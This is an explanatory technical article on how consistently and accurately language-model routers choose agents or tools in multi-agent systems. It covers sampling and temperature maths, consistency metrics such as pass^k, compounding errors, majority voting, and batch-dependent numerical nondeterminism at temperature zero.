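# Reliability of language models as routers in multi-agent systems

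## How a language model chooses the next agent or tool

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents share a piece of work. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and usually its own tools. Tools are functions, such as a database lookup or a payment, that ordinary program code runs at the model's request. Developers have used keyword rules and trained classifiers to decide which agent works on what, and when, but *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that approaches based on language models now dominate. A router is a language model call that makes this choice. Its candidates are the agents and tools it can choose from, and the route is the candidate it picks at one decision.

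A router can send the same request to different agents on different runs, where a run is one complete execution of the system on a request. For example, a support desk might have one agent each for billing, refunds and technical problems. If a customer writes "I was charged twice and now the app won't open", the router may send the message to billing on one run and to technical support on the next.

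### One decision, step by step

The model chooses based on its context, which is all the text it receives for the call. Program code assembles this context from the instructions, the candidates' names and descriptions, and the history so far. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, the documentation for a component of its AutoGen toolkit, includes a working template with slots for the agents' descriptions, the conversation and the list of eligible names. The template ends with the instruction "Only select one agent." At the support desk, the entry for the refunds agent might read "returns money for confirmed billing errors". Unless the history shows the refunds agent at work, that line may be the only information the router has about what the agent does, so Microsoft advises developers to write meaningful names and descriptions.

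Next the model writes its choice, which in a simple design is a label. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to sorting support tickets with the company's Claude models, lists the allowed categories in the prompt, permits one category per ticket, and asks for brief reasoning before the label. In other designs the model writes a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. In both cases the model only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model requests an operation and code performs it.

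A program must therefore parse the reply. Anthropic's sample code searches it for a label between two markers and returns an empty label if it finds none, which leaves the ticket unassigned. The system might then try again or fall back on a default queue. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently across runs, lists such retries, fallbacks and timeouts as a separate source of variation. A timeout can change what the system does even when the probabilities the model assigns to each option have not changed.

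The chosen agent then acts, and its output joins the history. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as two operations: an action produces an output from the current context, and an update then revises the context. The two repeat until the system meets a stopping condition. The paper separates them because an update may summarise the history or merge in a tool's result, which is a different job from answering. The router's second decision is therefore based on different text from its first. For example, the context may now include the billing agent's report of two identical charges or, if the technical agent went first, a report of a crashed login screen.

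Repeating the same request is a fair test of a router only if the whole context stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the context from the wider state of the system, which includes stored memory, available tools, live databases and the clock. Suppose the desk's software adds the customer's account record to the prompt, and the record changes between two runs. The model then receives different input even though the customer's message is identical, so a change of route is not evidence that the router is erratic.

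### Tokens, scores and temperature

Language models write in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model scores every token in its fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then selects one token and appends it to the context, and the model scores the vocabulary again.

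Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a refund request with four possible actions, each treated as a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. These scores convert to probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Given the same request and model, a decoder that samples, meaning that it draws at random according to the probabilities, would look up the order in roughly two runs out of three and escalate in one out of five.

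Lowering the temperature concentrates these probabilities on the highest-scoring candidates, and raising it spreads them out, but the ranking stays the same. In the toy example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%, and raising it to 2 lowers the chance to 45%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Anthropic's ticket router uses this setting. It removes the deliberate randomness, but on a shared server, small numerical differences between calls can still reverse two nearly tied scores. It also doesn't make the top-scoring candidate more likely to be the right one.

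Real agent or tool names usually span several tokens. If the desk's candidates are "transfer_to_billing_agent" and "transfer_to_refund_agent", both names start the same way, and the first token that differs determines the route. When the router reasons before it answers, as in Anthropic's template, the route may depend on how that reasoning begins. Opening with the duplicate charge makes a billing label more likely, and opening with the broken app makes it less likely, because the reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model generates the label.

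### Common arrangements

The simplest arrangement uses a router once, when a request arrives. LangChain's *Router*, from the documentation of an open-source framework for building agents, describes this as a preprocessing step in which one model call or a plain rule classifies the request and dispatches it, typically with no memory of earlier requests. LangChain's version can also split a query, send the parts to several agents at once and merge the answers, so billing could examine the charge while technical support looks at the app. Anthropic's ticket prompt allows only one label, so part of the difficulty in routing the customer's message comes from the router's design.

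An orchestrator also plans the task and chooses again after each agent reports back. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes Magentic, in which a manager agent draws up a plan, assigns work to specialists, checks a progress ledger after every round and revises the plan if the team stalls. The developer limits the number of rounds, stalls and resets (ten, three and two in the sample code), and the manager makes all the choices within those limits. An orchestrator at the support desk might consult billing, then technical support, then billing again after learning that the app locks out accounts with disputed payments.

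Agents can also pass a conversation directly to one another. In an example from OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* that is similar to the support desk, a triage agent hands over to a billing or refund agent, which is then responsible for replying to the customer. OpenAI contrasts this with a manager that calls specialists as tools and replies to the customer itself.

These arrangements differ in how often the system makes a routing decision. LangChain's *Multi-agent* counts the model calls needed when a user asks for coffee and then asks for it again. After a handoff the coffee agent is still active, so the second request takes two calls and no new routing decision. A one-off router has to choose again and takes three calls, while a main agent with subagents takes four. Fewer routing decisions give the system fewer chances to vary, but a user who reaches the wrong specialist stays there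 until that specialist hands over again.

In a group chat, all the agents share one conversation and a model picks the next speaker. Microsoft's AutoGen example gives a planner, a web searcher and a data analyst a question about basketball statistics. The sample run takes six turns: a plan, three searches, a calculation and a summary. The system broadcasts every reply to all participants, so the model processes a longer history each time it picks a speaker. Microsoft keeps this design in its newer Agent Framework, where a model, a fixed rotation or custom code can choose the next speaker.

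Fixed rules can also replace the model in the other arrangements. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* treats the authority to delegate and the routing rule as separate design choices, because a supervisor, a hierarchy or a group of peers can each follow preset transitions or choose the next step based on the current run.

The paper, published in 2026, treats a change in which agents are eligible as another separate choice. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, similarly distinguishes orchestration, the structure that connects the agents, from routing, the operation within it that determines which agent acts next. To tell whether a system is exposed to variable routing, one therefore has to find the points where a model's output selects the branch, which a diagram of the agents alone may not show.

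### Agents, tools and models as candidates

A language model can choose an agent in the same way it chooses a tool. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a refund agent that appears in the model's list of tools as "transfer_to_refund_agent", and LangChain's main agent also calls its subagents as tools. In both cases, the model reads descriptions and writes a name, and code then carries out the handoff or call. Because of this similarity, experiments on tool calling can stand in for studies that repeatedly test the choice between agents in isolation. They often have to, since few such studies exist.

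Choosing an agent is only partly like choosing a tool. A tool call needs correct arguments as well as the right name, so two runs can select the same tool and still do different things. A simple tool returns a result and stops, whereas an agent interprets the request, may call several tools and may pass the work on. Agents' responsibilities also tend to overlap. Guo and colleagues describe their functional boundaries as increasingly blurred. At the support desk, either the "billing" or the "refunds" agent could plausibly handle a duplicate charge, whereas the "look up order" and "send email" tools have separate functions.

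"Routing" also commonly means choosing a cheaper or stronger language model for a query. MoMA, a system by Guo and colleagues, makes both kinds of choice. It first tries to match the query to a specialised agent. If no agent fits, it predicts how well each available model would answer and weighs that against the price. Any of those models can at least attempt the query, so a poor choice mostly wastes money or lowers the quality of the answer. Agents differ in what they can access, so a technical agent without payment records cannot correct a double charge, however capable its model. Guo and colleagues warn that a wrong choice of agent can cascade through the workflow. Findings about model selection therefore apply only weakly to choosing agents for the support desk.

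### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs on the same input make the same choices, and accuracy is the share of choices that are right. A router can have either one without the other. For example, suppose that billing must confirm a charge before the refunds agent acts on it. The router can send the customer's message to either billing or technical support, since each can handle its half and pass on the rest, but sending it straight to refunds is an error. The counts below are invented.

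| Case | Routes in ten runs | Runs that agree with the commonest route | Right choices |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Consistent and right | Billing 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Consistent and wrong | Refunds 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Inconsistent between right and wrong | Billing 6, refunds 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Inconsistent between acceptable routes | Billing 6, technical 4 | 6 | 10 |

Sending the same message repeatedly would reveal the split between billing and refunds, but it would not reveal an error if the router always picked refunds. Greedy decoding would make the router more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If billing, the correct route, is the most likely choice, greedy decoding should correct most of the misroutes to refunds, but if refunds is the most likely choice, the router will make the same mistake every time.

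Accuracy scores can hide the difference between harmless and harmful inconsistency. If a router sends a ticket to billing 60% of the time and testers record billing as the only correct answer, it scores 60% whether the remaining runs go to technical support, which is harmless, or to refunds, which is harmful. Testing each ticket only once causes a different problem. An accuracy of 60% over many tickets might come from a router that is always right on some tickets and always wrong on others, or from one whose choice varies from run to run on every ticket, and the remedies would differ.

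Anthropic's guide sets separate targets for consistency and accuracy. The model should be at least 95% consistent on a standard set of inputs that the desk tests periodically, and, following industry benchmarks, it should send 90–95% of tickets to the right team on the first attempt. The accuracy target drops to 80% for unusual or complex tickets. The guide's sample evaluation code calls the model only once per ticket and compares the label with the expected one, which measures accuracy but not consistency. A desk that wants to measure both has to call the model repeatedly on each ticket.

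### When a route leads to an action

Two runs of a model may word an apology differently and serve the customer equally well, but runs that choose different routes call different tools. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a call to look up an order and a call to escalate a refund dispute differ by only a few tokens, yet they are different steps in a business process. The action changes what the system observes, and that observation enters the next context, so the two runs can diverge further.

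At the support desk, the billing agent might discover that the second charge is a temporary hold that the bank will release within days. A run that sent the request straight to the refunds agent could refund a charge that never settled. Running the request again would not recover the money and might send a second refund. A message telling the customer that the matter is closed is just as hard to take back. Variation between runs is also unfair, because two customers with the same complaint could receive different treatment by chance. A desk whose agents can only read records and draft replies can tolerate much more of this variation than one whose refunds agent can move money.

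## How sampling produces different routes in theory

A router that samples its choice will split identical requests between agents even when nothing else in the system changes. The size of the split depends on the probability the model gives each agent. Suppose the support desk receives a simpler message, "I was charged twice", for which billing is the only correct first route. The router outputs only a label, and a single token determines which one. In this illustration, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.80 for billing, 0.15 for refunds and 0.05 for technical support.

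### From scores to route probabilities

Softmax is the standard function that turns scores into probabilities. If candidate i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum in the denominator covers all the options. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The gap between the two leading scores is the margin. In the example the margin between billing and refunds is about 1.67, which gives odds of exp(1.67), or a little over 5 to 1. Halving the temperature doubles the effective margin and raises the odds to about 28 to 1.

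A developer can work out the effect of temperature from the probabilities at temperature 1, without seeing the scores. Since exp(zᵢ / T) is exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, changing the temperature from 1 to T makes each new probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/T). At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, and squaring the three probabilities gives 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing each by their total, 0.665, gives about 0.96 for billing, 0.03 for refunds and less than 0.01 for technical support.

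To sample, the decoder draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.80 selects billing, one from 0.80 to 0.95 selects refunds, and anything higher selects technical support. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output repeats if it starts from the same seed. Fixing the seed therefore makes the route repeatable if the scores are also identical, but it doesn't make the route any better. If the repeated draw is 0.87, this message goes to refunds every time.

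Some decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. In top-p sampling, the decoder keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, technical support drops out and the probability of billing rises to 0.84. With p at 0.75, only billing is left, so the router always picks it.

The power rule works only when one token determines the route. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is different from sharpening the probabilities of whole sequences, and call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent. Their two-token example also applies to agent names. Suppose a router gives "billing" a probability of 0.45, and "refund_card" and "refund_order" 0.275 each. If both refund names begin with the token "refund", that token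 has a probability of 0.55. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 0.60 and billing falls to 0.40, whereas squaring the probabilities of the three whole names would raise billing to 0.57. Greedy decoding would never choose billing, although it is the most likely of the three agents.

### How often runs agree

Two runs agree if both choose billing, both choose refunds or both choose technical support. At temperature 1, the probability of this is 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665. The probability that five runs all agree is the same sum with fifth powers, about 0.33, so sending this message five times would produce more than one route about two-thirds of the time.

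| Temperature | Billing | Refunds | Technical | Two runs agree | Five runs all agree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.962 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.257 | 0.149 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that the runs are independent. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, notes that tools that keep state can break this assumption, for example when an earlier run has modified a shared database.

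Scheduling entropy puts the spread into a single number. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, define it as

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and measure it in bits. It is zero when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely. With three candidates it can't exceed 1.58 bits. The example has 0.88 bits at temperature 1, falling to 0.25 at temperature 0.5 and rising to 1.36 at temperature 2.

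Entropy does not measure accuracy. Swapping the probabilities of billing and refunds would leave it at 0.88 bits while sending most customers to the wrong agent. Zhu and colleagues describe each pᵢ as the probability that an agent is the best candidate, but the spread of routes depends on the probability that the orchestrator picks that agent. Entropy also depends on which choices are included in the calculation. If half of a desk's tickets always go to billing and the other half always go to technical support, pooling all the tickets gives an entropy of 1 bit, even though the router is consistent on every ticket. Zhu and colleagues pool calls across models and tasks in part of their analysis, so those figures do not measure how much one orchestrator varies on one request.

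*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents that use tools, introduced pass^k, which measures success rather than agreement. It is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the working program. For a single task with success probability p, pass^k is p^k. If success means choosing billing, pass^5 in the example is 0.33, almost the same as the probability that all five runs agree. If success meant choosing refunds, the five runs would agree just as often, but pass^5 would be below 0.0001.

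Pass^5 distinguishes the two routers described in the discussion of accuracy above, which both choose correctly 60% of the time. If the first is always right on 60% of tickets and always wrong on the rest, its pass^5 is 0.60. If the second has a 60% chance of being right on every ticket, its pass^5 is 0.08. Raising the overall accuracy to the fifth power would give 0.08 for both routers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore computes the measure for each task before averaging.

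Milletarì and Kundu show that raising a router's observed accuracy to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. This method effectively allows the same successful run to count more than once. For a router whose true accuracy is 0.80, the estimate of pass^3 would average 0.55 over many ten-run tests, compared with a true value of 0.51. *τ-bench* instead counts the possible sets of three different runs. If a router is right in eight runs out of ten, all three runs are right in 56 of the 120 possible sets, which gives an estimate of 0.47, compared with 0.51 from cubing 0.8.

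### When the model reasons before it chooses

When a router reasons first, the probability of a route is a sum over all the reasoning texts that the decoder might sample before the label:

P(route) = Σ P(text) × P(route given that text)

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses this formula for reasoning models in general, with any final answer in place of the route.

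Suppose 70% of the texts the router samples point to billing and 30% point to refunds, and that each text makes the label it points to 95% likely. If the router also samples the label, it chooses billing with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. If the developer switches to greedy decoding for the label alone, the probability becomes 0.70. The 70/30 split remains because it arises before the model reaches the label, so two runs agree only 58% of the time.

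A log of the label's probability would not reveal the split, because it would show 95% on every run, whichever agent the router chose. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) documents a related effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When the researchers asked a model to reason and answer again with its earlier answers still in the context, the probability of the answer rose almost to certainty after one round, but accuracy did not improve. The paper argues that ordinary reasoning has a weaker form of the same effect, even when the text never states the answer.

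Applying greedy decoding to the reasoning as well removes the deliberate randomness, but it commits the router to one text, which may not lead to the most probable route. For example, a model might have eight possible texts, one leading to refunds with probability 0.30 and seven leading to billing with probability 0.10 each. The most likely text leads to refunds, even though billing has 70% of the total probability. Squaring the probabilities of the eight texts, as a method that sharpens complete outputs would, gives refunds 56%, whereas squaring the totals for the two routes gives billing 84%. Arzhantsev and colleagues argue for the second approach because they think lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer should jointly support it, whereas sharpening complete outputs makes them compete.

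### Several decisions in a row

An orchestrator makes several choices within a run, so small error rates compound. If each of ten decisions has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. At 99% per decision, the chance of an error-free run falls below half at the 69th decision. Agreement between runs falls faster. If two runs matched on each decision with probability 0.665, they would match on all ten less than 2% of the time. At the lower temperature, where that probability is 0.93, they would match on all ten only 47% of the time.

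These products assume that decisions are independent, which is unlikely when every choice alters the context for the next one. For example, once the billing agent has reported a duplicate charge, the refunds agent is an easy second choice. Without independence, 98% accuracy at each of ten decisions could leave anywhere from 80% to 98% of runs free of errors. The lower figure applies if no run contains more than one error, and the upper figure if all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs.

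*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the assumption that subtasks succeed or fail independently in tool-calling agents, which serve here as a proxy for orchestrators. Models attempted subtasks alone and then in chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If the outcomes were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. That result comes from only eleven simulated environments, but the lower end of its 90% confidence interval, 45.5%, is still well above the predicted rate. Across 19 models and the nine environments without suspected grading problems, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical.

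Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because an agent working through a chain does not have to pass every intermediate check it would face if given the subtasks separately. *APIFlow-Bench* also suggests that, within an environment, a model that handles the early subtasks tends to handle the later ones. The benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations, so the result is evidence against simply multiplying success rates but doesn't establish how strongly an orchestrator's errors cluster.

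The products also count every error as final, but some wrong routes are recoverable. If the technical agent receives the message about the double charge, it can hand the message back with a note that the problem concerns payments, and the orchestrator will then very likely choose billing. The error cannot be corrected this way once a refunds agent has paid out the money. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 agent runs that contained a mistake and found that 69.5% never recovered to solve the task. If the same share of wrong routes were unrecoverable, ten decisions at 98% accuracy would leave about 87% of runs on course to succeed, up from 82%. This estimate is rough because language models judged the recoveries and the mistakes were of all kinds, not only routing errors. In the study, software engineering agents often recovered without noticing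 the error, while agents operating a computer noticed it and stayed stuck.

In failed runs, the first error often comes early and goes uncorrected. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Anthropic's Claude to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These runs show how a bad early decision can persist through later ones, but because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

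*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes independent compounding as a useful null model, or baseline for comparison, that no one has confirmed as a law. If errors don't compound independently, the survey predicts that runs will either go well or derail completely. The support desk's average error rate per decision would then be a poor predictor of how many customers have a thoroughly bad experience.

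### Majority voting

One way to reduce variation is to ask the router several times and follow the majority. This idea comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which samples several pieces of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

With two candidates and three independent votes, the right route wins if it receives two votes or three. If its probability on each vote is p, it wins with probability

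p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Voting therefore raises the probability of a correct route from 0.80 to 0.896, but lowers it from 0.40 to 0.352. Consistency improves in both cases. The chance that two decisions agree rises from 0.68 to 0.81 in the first case and from 0.52 to 0.54 in the second, even though the router in the second case is now wrong more often. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) shows that as the number of votes grows, the winner converges on the answer the model is most likely to give.

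With more than two candidates, voting can favor the right agent even when the router picks it less than half the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but scatters its wrong answers. Suppose a router picks the right agent with probability 0.40 and each of three wrong agents with probability 0.20. Taking three votes and breaking ties at random raises the right agent's chance to about 0.45, whereas with a single rival it fell from 0.40 to 0.352. Scattered errors may be uncommon in routing. At the support desk, most misrouted billing messages would go to the refunds agent, because its job is so similar to the billing agent's.

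Voting is useful mainly when the model reasons before choosing a route. If a single token settles the route, greedy decoding picks the most likely candidate in one call, and unlimited votes would converge on the same candidate. When the route depends on sampled reasoning, no single call shows which route is most likely overall, but repeated sampling can estimate it. In the example with eight possible texts, voting would favour billing even though the most likely text leads to refunds. The vote has to happen before any agent acts, because voting over completed runs could mean that several refunds had already been issued.

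Voting can't correct an error that most runs share. With three runs, voting improved the results of tool-using agents by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes these small gains to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a mistaken path, so that repeated runs reach the same wrong answer.

### Probabilities that need measuring

These calculations need the probability of each route, which theory does not provide. When the router reasons first, the score of its label can't be used as that probability, so a developer has to estimate it by repeating the call and counting the results. Mehta derives a margin of error for the share of runs that give the most common answer, valid at 95% confidence whatever the true share. It is ±0.78 for three runs, which is too wide to be useful for a number between 0 and 1, and still ±0.30 for 20 runs. The bound is deliberately cautious, but even the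 ordinary standard error is about 0.13 for ten runs of a router that picks billing 80% of the time.

Running the same tickets more times does not make up for having few tickets. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 0.073 for the average success rate. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have understated the error as 0.025, about a third of its real size, because repeating a task gives no information about tasks outside the test.

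Average accuracy can also wrongly predict that voting will help. Suppose a router choosing between two agents is always right on half of a desk's tickets and right 40% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 70%, and the voting formula applied to that figure predicts an improvement to 78%. But voting leaves the easy tickets unchanged and makes the hard ones worse, so accuracy drops to 68%. Predicting the effect requires knowing how the probability of a correct choice varies from ticket to ticket and, for an orchestrator, how much an error at one decision raises the chance of an error at another. Both depend on the model, the prompt and the requests customers actually send.

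## Tests of model serving at temperature zero

A router at temperature zero can still route the same input differently, because small numerical differences between calls can reverse the order of two nearly tied scores. Tests of model serving show where these differences come from and how often they change a token.

Nearly all of these tests compare generated text or token scores, not choices from a list of agents. They explain how a router's choice can change at temperature zero, but they don't measure how often it does.

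### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding means that the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 also gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

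In real formats, which keep more digits, the order of additions can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, gives an example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. Every layer of a language model computes sums with thousands of terms, so the model's final scores depend slightly on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

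### From server load to a different route

A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) works most efficiently when it has plenty to do in parallel. Low-level programs called kernels do the arithmetic, and when the batch is large, a kernel can give each of the GPU's cores whole sums to compute. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may instead split each sum across several cores and then combine the subtotals. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about an open-source serving system, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

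Other customers' traffic can therefore change the scores for a support ticket. Suppose a single token determines the route, and billing scores 12.500 while refunds scores 12.498. Greedy decoding picks billing by a margin of 0.002. If the server is busier on the next run, the new order of addition might lower the score for billing to 12.498 and raise the score for refunds to 12.499. Greedy decoding would then pick refunds. Changes this small would not change the route in the earlier example, where the margin was 1.67.

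Many servers use coarser numbers than these. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available values near 12.5 are 0.0625 apart, so both scores would round to 12.5 and the route would depend on how the software breaks ties. With this spacing, a rounding difference could move either score by 0.0625.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes varying output to ordinary kernels' lack of batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. If the server received exactly the same batch again, it would return the same answers, but a user can't control the other requests in the batch. The lab argues that a popular explanation, that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for text generation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, and the calculations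 that generate text normally don't depend on which core finishes first. Servers that run on other kinds of chip also lack batch invariance.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or version of GPUs can also alter a model's responses. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

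### A thousand identical requests

In the best-known test, Thinking Machines Lab sent Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common reply appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match at most 8% of the time.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". At that point, two replies picked at random would still match 98% of the time. Most of the variation came later, as each difference changed the context for the tokens that followed.

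A router that writes only a label stops long before the 103rd token, while one that reasons for several hundred tokens passes many points where two runs could diverge. But runs on other prompts could diverge sooner. The opening of a famous physicist's biography is easy to predict, whereas an ambiguous ticket could produce a near tie at the first token of the label.

The text can also change without changing the route. Queens is part of New York City, so the two groups of replies agreed on the fact. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research on models that are now old, in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated temperature-zero runs. The paper adds that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question, were often much more stable than the text around them. A route is more like a final answer of this kind than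 a longer text such as a biography.

### How close a tie has to be

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the margins at which a different batch changes the top token. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 points. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. Batching changed the top token at 62 points (0.19%), all with margins below 0.05. Of all the points with margins that small, only 4.4% changed.

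That test used float16, a 16-bit format whose steps are an eighth the size of those in bfloat16. In a later test in bfloat16, flips occurred at margins of up to 0.5. With two candidates, a margin of 0.5 means probabilities of about 62% and 38%, which is not very close to a tie. The typical flip happened at a margin of 0.125, or about 53% to 47%. If larger models behave similarly, a router that gives billing 80% and refunds 15% would be well outside this range.

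The study closest to a test of a one-token route is Khatri (2026), *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, which examines monitoring tools that read a model's internal activity. Khatri ran three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and compared the tokens that greedy decoding produced. The table shows these results beside a comparison of number formats by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty.

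| Number format | Top token flips, out of 32,640 (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | First token differs (Khatri) | Runs on different tokens by the 20th (Khatri) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| float32 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| float16 | 45 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| bfloat16 | 320 | 2.1% | 25% |

The 2.1% figure is probably too high for a router with clear instructions. Khatri fed the models raw film reviews, text messages and questions, and many different words could plausibly follow a film review. A router that must choose from a short list usually has fewer plausible next tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a small model continuing unfamiliar prose had a margin below 4 at about 88% of points, compared with 41% for an instruction-tuned model solving maths problems, and they warn against comparing flip rates across such different settings. However, 2.1% could be too low for a ticket that falls between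 two agents.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs, whether or not the top token changes. They gave four models ten questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, ran each configuration 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, and repeated this on four types of accelerator chip. They compared runs only up to the first token that differed, so that the probabilities being compared always followed the same text. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points.

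Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied most. The token scores varied by similar amounts throughout the range, but softmax reduces the effect near 0 and 1. For example, when a model chooses between two tokens, widening the gap between their scores by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991. The variation was similar across models from different companies and across sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models reproduce their answers more consistently because they assign higher probabilities to their chosen tokens or write shorter answers, not because their arithmetic varies less.

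They also suggest that a developer could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate the risk. This would suit a router that writes only a label, since the developer could log the margin at the deciding token and flag tickets where it is small. As with sampling, the label's score is not enough if the router reasons before writing the label.

The studies disagree about whether larger batches cause more variation. Fu and colleagues found that they do, whereas the typical disturbance that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the disturbance disappears at some combinations of text length and batch size. With texts of 512 tokens, one model's scores were the same at every batch size tested. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 disturbed the margin at about 54% of points, and a batch of 32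 disturbed none. A developer who tested a router with prompts of a length that avoids the disturbance would see perfect consistency, but might lose it after adding one more agent description.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with its default kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

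*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown in SGLang, which had adopted the same approach. SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second across the paper's workloads. The mode applies to the whole batch, so if one request needs a repeatable answer, all of them have to use the slower kernels. With eleven requests running, one such request cut the server's output by 56%, from 931 tokens per second to 415. If a support desk shares a server with other applications, making its router repeatable would slow them all down.

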